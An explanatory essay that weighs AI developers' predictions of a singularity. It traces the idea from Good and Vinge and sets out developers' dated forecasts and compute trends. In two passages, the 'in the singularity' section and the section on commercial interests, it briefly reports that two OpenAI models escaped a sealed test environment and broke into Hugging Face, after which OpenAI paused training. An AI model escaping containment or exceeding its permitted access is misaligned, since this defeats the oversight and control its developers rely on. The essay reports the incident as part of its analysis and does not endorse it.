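# Are AI developers' predictions of rapid technological progress after a singularity credible?

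## What is a technological singularity, and what would follow it?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine intelligence changes the world too quickly or too strangely for people to foresee. Most versions of the idea begin with artificial intelligence (AI) that can do the work of the people who build AI. Such a system could help design a better one, which could design a better one still, and technology might then advance as far in a few years as it otherwise would in decades. For a long time the idea appeared mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums, but the companies that build the most capable AI systems now include it in their public forecasts.

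Those forecasts combine four claims: that AI will automate AI research, that AI progress will then accelerate, that the acceleration will carry over to the rest of science and technology, and that the economy will be transformed within years. Someone could accept some of these claims and reject others, for example by believing that AI will soon write better AI but doubting that it will cure diseases any sooner.

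### Where the idea came from

In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about how accelerating technological progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge quoted the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, not machines smarter than people.

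I. J. Good, a British statistician, brought machines into the idea of a singularity. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes a route that starts with a machine whose latent intelligence matches a small lizard's. A far larger budget would then produce the equal of a human baby, and a little more money would produce a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. At that stage Good expected "an explosive development in science", faster than any before it, with medicine making giant strides every month. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought that unlikely. An associate editor of the volume added in brackets that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. That doubt is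 still reasonable, although the editor's example, psychical research, is dated.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave a widely quoted version of the idea. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People would then never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

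Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, named the idea in a 1983 magazine article and gave it its best-known form in the 1993 paper, written for a NASA symposium. He argued by analogy with evolution that progress would be fast. Natural selection tests designs in the world, over generations. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, and a superhuman mind would run such experiments faster still. Vinge thought the singularity required superhuman intelligence, which could come from AI, computer networks, closer links between people and computers, or improvements to the human brain. Without it, he foresaw only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

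The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) argued that technological change has always been exponential and that people misjudge the future because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. He estimated that the pace of technical innovation doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. His singularity is the nearly vertical part of that curve, during which humans merge with their machines. Like Good and Vinge, he gave dates for his predictions, some of which have already passed.

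### Three meanings of one word

By 2007 the term had so many meanings that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained they were being blended into "Singularity paste" and sorted them into three schools. Kurzweil's school is accelerating change, in which advances in technology speed up further advances, along smooth curves that forecasters can extend. Good's is the intelligence explosion, in which smarter designers make even smarter designers, and so on. Vinge's is the event horizon, a point beyond which forecasts made today fail. It is named after the boundary around a black hole from which no light returns.

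The modest versions of the three ideas support one another, but the strong versions conflict. A forecaster who extends the price curve of computer chips to 2099, straight through the arrival of superhuman AI, denies both the horizon and the explosion, since an explosion would throw progress off the old curve. The ideas also need different evidence. Half a century of steadily cheaper computing is good evidence for accelerating change, but little evidence about whether machines can improve machines at a rising rate.

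The intelligence explosion is the meaning that matters most for the developers' predictions, and the philosopher David Chalmers gave it the most careful treatment in *The Singularity* (2010). He turned Good's paragraph into an argument whose premises are that human-level AI will exist before long, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, and that this AI will soon lead to superintelligence. Disasters, or a decision to stop, could interrupt the sequence at any point. Chalmers defines superintelligence as AI at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. AI developers often use a lower standard, AI that beats the best human experts in nearly every field.

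Chalmers's argument is weaker on speed than its reputation suggests. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. He thought "within years" was a reasonable guess for the later steps but did not base his argument on it. Reaching superintelligence also depends on what he called a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers described how this thesis might fail. If a 10% gain in one generation leads to only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began, even though every machine is more intelligent than the one that designed it and the generations never end.

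### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Accelerating" can describe very different curves. In the table below, all three curves start at 1 and reach 2 after two years. The linear curve adds the same amount every year, and the exponential curve doubles every two years. On the hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The hyperbolic column follows a 1996 example from Yudkowsky, which Chalmers reprints. In it, AI systems design the processors they run on and need two years of their own working time to double the speed, so each doubling takes half as much calendar time as the last.

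| Years elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 3.99 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 400 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |
| 20 | 11 | 1,024 | no finite value |

If a quantity doubles in two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, it will double infinitely many times within four years. Mathematicians call this a singularity. An exponential curve, whose doubling time is constant, never has one. It also has no "knee" of the kind Kurzweil writes about, because where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph.

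Shrinking doubling times are not enough by themselves, either. If successive doublings take a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, so the curve stays finite at every date. Kurzweil's "double exponential" growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, behaves roughly this way, and he acknowledges that his growth rates remain finite.

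Exponential growth is easy to confuse with hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil expected twenty years' worth of progress, at the pace of 2000, to take fourteen years, and the next twenty years' worth to take seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess followed a series of intervals, each half as long as the last, to its fifteenth step, some 27 years out, where all the technological change of the twentieth century fits into about eight hours. Bess rightly calls this absurd, but a series that halves at every step is hyperbolic. Under Kurzweil's exponential rule, in which the pace doubles every decade, the same amount of change would still take nearly three years at that date.

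No physical quantity will become infinite. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics would end the process at some point, and Vinge, answering critics in 1998, said he had meant a point where a smooth, simple model fails, not a literal infinity. Hyperbolic growth is still a useful description of a limited period. For AI, the important questions are whether its doubling times are shrinking, how quickly, and what would stop them from shrinking further.

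### How developers make a model, and what improves it

Good guessed in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Chalmers doubted that anyone would reach human-level AI by writing the program by hand. Both guesses fit today's leading models, which are neural networks. These are very large collections of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer.

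The parameters start out random. Developers give the network a stretch of text and have it predict the next word or fragment of a word. They compare the prediction with the real text, calculate how to adjust each parameter to make the error slightly smaller, and repeat this over trillions of fragments. To predict text well, the network has to learn a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning. Developers then have it attempt tasks such as programming problems, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a correct answer.

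Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per fragment of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause, would finish in a week.

The other ingredient is algorithms, which loosely means the methods used to build and train the network, including how it is laid out, which data it is trained on and in what order, and the rule for adjusting its parameters. Better methods reach the same ability with less compute. If a developer buys four times as many chips and also finds methods that need only a third of the compute, the result is equivalent to having twelve times the compute with the old methods. Researchers call this combined figure effective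 compute. Finding better methods also takes compute, because researchers test most ideas with small training runs. This research compute is separate from the compute used to train the final model.

AI can feed back into its own development most quickly through better algorithms, because they are software and the next training run can use them at once, while more chips require factories and power stations. The strongest predictions of an explosion place the feedback loop in algorithms.

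### The chain from AI research to economic growth

AI developers predict that AI systems will take over the work of AI researchers, including proposing ideas, writing code, running trial trainings and interpreting the results. A laboratory with a few thousand researchers would then have the equivalent of many more, working at machine speed, and would find better methods sooner. Those methods would produce models that are even better at research. Applying these models to biology, materials and energy would speed up discoveries there too. New products and cheap automated labour would then raise economic growth.

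Rapid improvement in AI would not guarantee rapid progress in other areas. Chalmers describes some abilities as self-amplifying, meaning that having more of the ability makes it easier to build systems with more of it. Programming is a plausible example. Most things people care about, such as doing science or being happy, are not self-amplifying, and they will increase rapidly only to the extent that they are correlated with an ability that is. Chalmers found such a correlation more believable for science than for happiness but regarded neither as settled. An AI system might become superb at improving AI, where a computer can run the experiments, but still have to wait for cells to grow in biology experiments.

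The chain also doesn't specify how long each stage takes, and the early literature contains little analysis of this. *Singularity*, a 1998 post by the economist Robin Hanson, argues that most people would accept that humanity's descendants may become unimaginably different over a billion years. Vinge claimed this could happen within a few years, so the disagreement was entirely about timing, and Hanson objected that Vinge had offered no real analysis of it. Much of the later work on AI progress tries to provide that analysis.

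### Can anyone forecast past the horizon?

Two claims in Vinge's original essay are hard to reconcile. He described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded", but he also predicted much faster progress beyond it, with developments once expected in a million years arriving within a century. That prediction relies on a theory of how intelligence speeds up research, which is itself one of our models. If we must discard them all, we have no basis for predicting rapid progress, or for predicting stagnation or machines that lose interest in science. Anyone who forecasts decades of progress in the years after a singularity needs to explain why that theory would still hold.

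In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and thirteen did. Several rejected Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Hanson argued that anyone with a human level of understanding could grasp higher minds at least in general terms, if slowly, and complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped intelligent people from thinking. Vinge admitted he had no decisive counter-argument. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he defended a milder one, that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

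A future that is less understandable can still be foreseeable. The best reply to the puzzle therefore seems to be that the forecast extends a mechanism people can observe before any horizon arrives. Yudkowsky illustrates the horizon with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He points out that to know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it did. But a poor player who had seen its results could still have bet on it to win. Good made a similar distinction. He wrote that later machines would all have ultraintelligent designers, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?", but he did not doubt that they would devise some.

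The reply holds only up to a point. If AI does a measurable share of AI research today, and progress has quickened as that share has grown, then extending the pattern by one or two rounds of improvement is ordinary forecasting, with the usual risks. Extending it by twenty rounds assumes that no new obstacle will turn up in systems nobody has yet seen. The horizon is therefore gradual, with forecasts becoming less reliable as the rounds add up rather than impossible past a fixed point. How uncertain it is to forecast several decades' progress in a few years depends on how many rounds that progress needs.

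Before any singularity, researchers can test whether AI can carry out research unaided, whether laboratories that rely on it improve their models faster, and how much more effort each further improvement takes. Vinge also suggested some signs that a singularity was coming. Automation would spread to increasingly high-level jobs, and the best research organisations would no longer be short of scientists and engineers. Builders of large systems would also replace deterministic engineering with methods better described in biological terms. Neural networks, which developers train instead of writing line by line, look a lot like what he had in mind.

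Vinge also described ways the singularity might fail to happen. Hardware might stop improving because nobody could automate the design of anything so complex. Or the effectiveness of software might grow only as the logarithm of hardware power, a guess he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" (Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip). Each tenfold gain in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to what software could do, and a millionfold gain would add only six times that amount.

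## What have AI developers predicted?

Some developers have given a probability and a date, so their predictions can be checked once the date passes. Others have said only that the singularity is here, which is too vague for any event to contradict. Most of the dated forecasts are about the first of the four claims, that AI will automate AI research.

### AI that does AI research

The most explicit forecast comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gave a 60% or higher chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028, meaning that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, could train its own successor without human help. He gave a 30% chance for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026, though he thought a weaker model might do this as a demonstration within a year or two.

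Clark believes AI can already do much of the engineering behind AI models, perhaps all of it, but he doesn't know how much of the research it can do, because it has not yet come up with radically new ideas. For that reason, he thinks 2027 is probably too early. But he also thinks the field rarely needs such ideas, because researchers mostly take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks and fix it.

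Clark writes that if nothing of the kind happens by the end of 2028, the current technology will have shown "some fundamental deficiency". This is too strong, because a 60% forecast leaves a 40% chance of missing the date, in some cases by only a few months. Still, Clark says in advance what would count against the forecast, which few forecasters do.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has set target dates instead of giving probabilities. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that he called the intern only "plausible" by its date. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as preferring to define the 2028 researcher rather than "satisfy everyone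 with a definition for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system with about the full range of human cognitive abilities). According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, added that the planned system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI".

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built its AI intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had already told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks. But OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result, and the definition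 allows a lot of human help.

The same is true of the 2028 goal, since OpenAI wants a researcher that "can work under human supervision". Clark forecasts AI research with no humans involved. OpenAI's date is nine months earlier than his, but its target is much easier to reach, so OpenAI could meet it even if Clark is wrong.

### From automation to acceleration

AI could take over research without speeding it up much if each improvement were harder to find than the last. The claim that AI will greatly speed up research therefore needs its own support, and developers word it more carefully than the headlines suggest.

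In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that "based on internal results" he strongly expects the current pace of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human help. Read strictly, this predicts steady progress rather than acceleration. He goes further, saying that the next few years will probably bring jumps in ability at least as large as recent ones, and that AI will increasingly drive its own development. He also thinks progress comes mainly from computing power, and that new algorithms are largely discoveries made along the way. If he is right, a laboratory that gained a million automated researchers but no new chips might speed up less than the strongest predictions assume.

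Other developers say that a mild form of self-improvement has already begun. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman called it "larval" because people were using AI tools to build better AI, but no system was rewriting its own code unaided. He added that if AI let researchers do ten years' work in a year, or in a month, the rate of progress would obviously be very different. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, spoke of "soft self-improvement" in an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), meaning that coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs on their own) make engineers much more productive. Both men describe people working faster with AI. A tool that doubled everyone's output once would fit that description, but it would give progress only a single speed-up. An intelligence explosion would require each better model to speed up progress further.

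### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), which Clark wrote with his colleague Marina Favaro, sets out three possible futures and gives no dates for them.

In one scenario, the trend stalls. The judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more data and computing power, or chips and electricity might run short. Anthropic thinks today's models would still change a great deal as more companies adopted them, with 100 employees increasingly able to do the work of 1,000. It considers a stall unlikely because every ability it can measure has so far followed the same curve without levelling off. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because growth that eventually levels off often follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential early on. On the standard S-curve, a quantity that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is still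 growing at 90% of its original percentage rate.

In another scenario, AI does most of the development work while people choose the research directions and judge the results. Efficiency gains compound, and 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic believes its evidence points to this scenario, but notes that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, a principle known as Amdahl's law. The company has already met this limit, since its people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

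The qualification is hard to reconcile with the larger numbers. Anthropic suggests that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If people still had to do 5% of the original work at their old speed, the whole project could go at most twenty times faster, however fast the AI was. For 100 people to match 100,000, the human share would have to fall to 0.1%.

In the last scenario, full recursive self-improvement, AI systems design their successors, people mostly check and oversee, and the pace depends on computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods. Anthropic calls this "plausible" but says it has not happened yet and is not inevitable. Clark's personal forecast is therefore bolder than the document he co-wrote a little later. The two are compatible, because full recursive self-improvement could follow a short period in which people still set the direction.

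### Dates for AGI

Several developers predict when AI will reach a certain level of ability rather than when it will automate research. They define that level so differently that two people who name the same year may be predicting different things.

Hassabis told Axios in May 2026 that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, with 2029 possible. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that by October his estimate was two to three years, which means late 2028 to late 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human. He has proposed testing for it by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

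Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, uses a much lower threshold. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he defines minimal AGI as AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and full AGI as AI that covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories. He put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%.

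Legg and Hassabis may disagree, although they seem to agree. Legg told Hannah Fry in an interview that full AGI would follow minimal AGI by three to six years. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would arrive between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis expects something very similar at least a year earlier. Legg may since have shortened his three-to-six-year estimate.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks readers to suppose that a "country of geniuses" appears around 2027, made up of 50 million people who are each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He wrote that AI this powerful could be "as little as 1–2 years away" but also "considerably further out". He argues that if the exponential trend continues, which he calls "not certain", AI will surpass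 people at practically every task within a few years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes that condition, but introduces the essay as showing Amodei's "strong belief" that the country of geniuses will be here within a year or two.

Altman's date is less precise. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, June 2026) reported his forecast and noted that rival AI billionaires expected AI to do so sooner.

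### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Altman opened his 2025 essay by saying that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Although forecasts are supposed to fail past that point, he then predicted systems that work out novel insights in 2026, perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. He also described progress as "one smooth curve", an exponential that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This matches Kurzweil's idea of accelerating change rather than Good's intelligence explosion. In Altman's version, the change is gentle because people get used to each new wonder before the next arrives.

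In July 2026 Altman went further, saying on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and is now a rival, responded to a post about the incident and other recent advances with "We are in the Singularity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Musk had been making the same argument since January. The remark included no definition or date, so there is little in it to test.

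Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would need AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, whereas these models were trying to complete a task people had given them. Riemer and Peter (2026) also reject Altman's claim in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. Jackson's objection about independence is fair, but machines that follow human instructions could still produce the rapid improvement that Good called an intelligence explosion.

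Hassabis ended Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying "we're at the foothills of the singularity". In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (Albergotti, 2026), he explained that to him the word "means the era that we're in", a definition under which his statement cannot be false. He admitted to Axios that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative" and said he had chosen them to make governments and economists prepare. Amodei avoids the word "singularity" and speaks of "the AI exponential".

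### Who predicts a transformed world

The claims about other technology and the economy come mostly from chief executives' essays and interviews. Altman imagined that by 2035 people might go from "solving high-energy physics one year to beginning space colonization the next". He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear while the world gets richer very quickly. He also expects the cost of intelligence to fall to near that of electricity. But he also wrote that the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in the ways that matter most, since people will still love their families and swim in lakes. Amodei has written of a "compressed" century of biological progress and warns of massive job losses. Hassabis said in a conversation hosted by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster.

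The table groups the main predictions by claim. It omits Legg, whose dates are for when AI will reach a level of ability, not for the effects of that ability, and Musk, whose remark is too vague to classify.

| | AI automates AI research | AI progress accelerates | Other technology accelerates | The economy is transformed within years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Supervised AI researcher by March 2028 | Yes, in "larval" form already | Yes, dramatically by 2035 | Yes, in the 2030s, but gradually |
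| Amodei | Follows if AI beats humans at essentially everything | Expects rapid progress if the trend continues | Yes, especially biology | Yes, with massive job losses |
| Hassabis | Follows from AGI in two to three years | Yes, in "soft" form already | Yes, with physics an early target | Yes, faster than the Industrial Revolution |
| Clark | About 60% by the end of 2028, without humans | Yes, AI already speeds up researchers | Yes, but the physical world will lag | Large changes, no date |
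| Pachocki | AI will increasingly drive its own development | Equal or larger jumps within a few years | Hopes for it, no date | Hopes for it, no date |
| Anthropic | Mostly: likely. Fully: plausible | Yes, unless the trend stalls | Expected if self-improvement is full | Not immediately |

Pachocki comes closest to asserting only the first two claims. He says aligned AI could bring new therapies and material abundance, but he doesn't forecast them. Anthropic expects AI that can do AI research to be good at other sciences too, but it declines to predict a quick change in how industry, society or markets work. It points out that more intelligence cannot show what a drug does over decades of use. Clark also expects slow processes such as drug trials to delay progress, though he foresees a "machine economy" of firms that own many computers and employ few people. A reader can therefore accept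 everything in OpenAI's and Anthropic's research reports without accepting that the economy will be transformed within years.

### Dissent inside the industry

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who spent over a decade at Meta, is the best-known sceptic among industry researchers. He has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence by learning to predict text, and that AI will need to learn how the physical world behaves. If he is right, automating today's kind of AI research would mostly improve systems that cannot reach human-level intelligence, unless the automated researchers also found a new approach. He also disputes the economic forecasts. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gave his rebuttal of Amodei's warnings about jobs the headline "Dario Is Wrong".

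Other researchers at Meta dissent more mildly. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) describe self-improvement as dangerous and say it may take time to achieve fully. They want laboratories to build AI that is good at doing research with people, from the first idea to the experiment, so that both improve together. Their disagreement is as much about what to aim for as about what will happen, and their recommendation looks much like the future Anthropic considers likely, in which people still set the direction.

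### Do commercial interests discredit the predictions?

These companies sell AI and need enormous sums to build it. An investor who expects a machine that can replace researchers will pay more for shares than one who expects a better chatbot. Shah (2025) notes in *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman* that OpenAI announced its research timeline as it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital. Start-ups benefit too. According to Clark, Recursive Superintelligence raised $500 million to automate AI research. Bold goals also attract ambitious researchers, who want to work where they think the breakthrough will happen.

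A prediction can be true even if the speaker has a motive to make it, but the motive makes it weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a company would predict automated research if it were really coming, and a 60% chance if it were not. Someone who thought the chances were even before hearing the prediction should then raise their estimate only to 60%. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to any speaker who would probably have said the same thing anyway, including sceptics such as LeCun, who has founded a company to pursue his alternative. Sincere predictions aren't conclusive either, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join an AI company.

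However, the same firms also say things that seem bad for business. Pachocki believes no lab has solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. OpenAI says it does not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Anthropic would like the world to have the option of a pause, and expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

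Such statements count for more when they require a sacrifice from the developer. A warning that a product may be too powerful is also a kind of advertisement, and Anthropic's offer requires no sacrifice until someone builds a way to verify a pause. Not all developers want to slow down, either. Hassabis calls for faster work on safety but told an interviewer in October that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation".

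OpenAI has given up more. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. By OpenAI's own figures, computing power for this kind of training fell sharply while teams rebuilt their systems. But when it placed further restrictions on its Astra model in August, researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop in Astra's share of the chips. If OpenAI were only pretending to believe that AI is dangerous and improving fast, it would have had little reason to interrupt its main training work. The pause is better evidence that OpenAI takes the danger seriously than that its predicted dates are right.

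The best reason to listen to developers is that they see unreleased models and internal experiments. This access gives Pachocki's expectation some weight, but outsiders cannot check the results behind it. Clark relied mainly on published papers, benchmarks and products, so anyone can examine his reasoning, and his job at Anthropic matters less to its credibility. Company leaders' forecasts were only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, so they were not pure salesmanship.

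## How fast are computing power, algorithms and capabilities improving?

Pachocki expects the current pace of progress to continue, and Anthropic argues that every ability it can measure has so far followed the same curve. Both claims depend on how fast progress is now and whether it is speeding up. Researchers try to measure this by counting chips and dollars, by estimating how much less computing power better methods need, and by testing finished models. Several of these measures show that progress sped up around 2024, but they give conflicting results on whether it sped up again in 2026.

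### Chips, spending and training compute

Many of the public figures on computing power come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. According to its *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023. The increase comes from both more chips and better ones. For example, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled.

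Spending by the leading developers is rising faster than that. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch estimates the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. A company's spending can grow faster than the world's chip supply only if it buys a larger share of the chips or pays more for them, so these rates will have to fall eventually.

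*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) cites an estimate that training compute grew ten-million-fold in ten years, or about fivefold a year. The essay *METR Time Horizons* cites a lower historical rate of three- to fourfold a year.

Outsiders have to guess the training compute of many recent models, and they seem to have often guessed too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In a forum post, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) relays a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. The exceptions may include Anthropic's largest models, according to one reply to the post.

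A training run of 10²⁶ operations is cheap by these companies' standards. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, so the run would take 28 million chip-hours. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the rent of an H100 at around $2 an hour in 2026. At that price the run would cost $56 million, or about $170 million if the chips worked at a third of full speed. Anthropic spends nearly sixty times as much in a quarter. Even if it trained several such models in a quarter, most of the money would have to go to other things, chiefly experiments and running Claude for customers. The size of the final training run is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power a laboratory uses to make progress.

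### How much computing power do better methods save?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress indirectly, by picking a fixed level of performance and comparing how much training compute models from different years needed to reach it. If a 2024 model needed 9 × 10²⁴ operations to reach some score and a 2025 model needed 3 × 10²⁴, then methods became three times as efficient in a year.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists infer technological progress from the growth that extra workers and machines cannot explain. Any mistake about the inputs distorts the estimate of progress. If outsiders increasingly overestimate how much compute goes into new models, as Kaplan's figures suggest they may have, they will credit chips with gains that came from better methods.

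For several years the usual estimate of algorithmic progress was about threefold a year, based on a study by Ho and colleagues of how well hundreds of language models predict text. Gundlach and colleagues summarise that result as a gain of more than 10,000-fold in ten years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) later estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. One reason for the difference is that the later paper scores models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), so its estimate also includes improvements in how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text.

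The gap between the two estimates compounds. Over three years, threefold annual progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 27, and sixfold progress cuts it by 216. The choice of estimate also changes whether compute or methods contribute more to growth. If training compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute, which combines chips and methods, grows twelvefold on the older estimate and twenty-four-fold on the newer one. Because the factors multiply, the natural way to divide this growth between them is by their logarithms, which attributes 44% of it to methods on the older estimate and 56% on the newer one.

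Kaplan goes further and writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, whereas Pachocki gives most of the credit to computing power. Both could be right if most of the gains come from better methods and most of those methods come from experiments on very large numbers of chips. That would fit Kaplan's description of compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research and Pachocki's view that new algorithms are by-products of scaling up.

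Gundlach and colleagues concluded that methods which save the same proportion of compute at every model size account for only a minor share of the total gain. Most of it came from methods that save a larger proportion at larger scales, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Such a method might halve the compute needed for a small model and cut it by 95% for a huge one. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the model size and the older method chosen for comparison, a complication that matters more than the choice between three and six.

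The results of Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, fit this. They trained small models, using at most 10¹⁹ operations, with the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. Patel and Han think research on model design was valuable mainly because it made very large training runs possible, which a test on small models cannot show. They also tested only public methods, on fairly easy questions, so the laboratories' own rate could be higher at any scale.

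If much of the gain from better algorithms appears only at large scale, automated researchers could invent excellent methods and still have to wait for more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme model in which better algorithms raise ability only when there is enough training compute to exploit them.

### Scoring the models

A benchmark is usually useful for only a short time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and they can hardly score higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A graph of MMLU scores would show progress stopping in 2024, although models kept improving in ways the test could no longer measure.

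Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, gets round this by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Methods of this kind use data on which models pass which tests to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. In the version Epoch uses for a related index of mathematics problems, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty answers correctly half the time. This kind of method can compare an old model with a new one even if they took different tests, provided results from other models link those tests.

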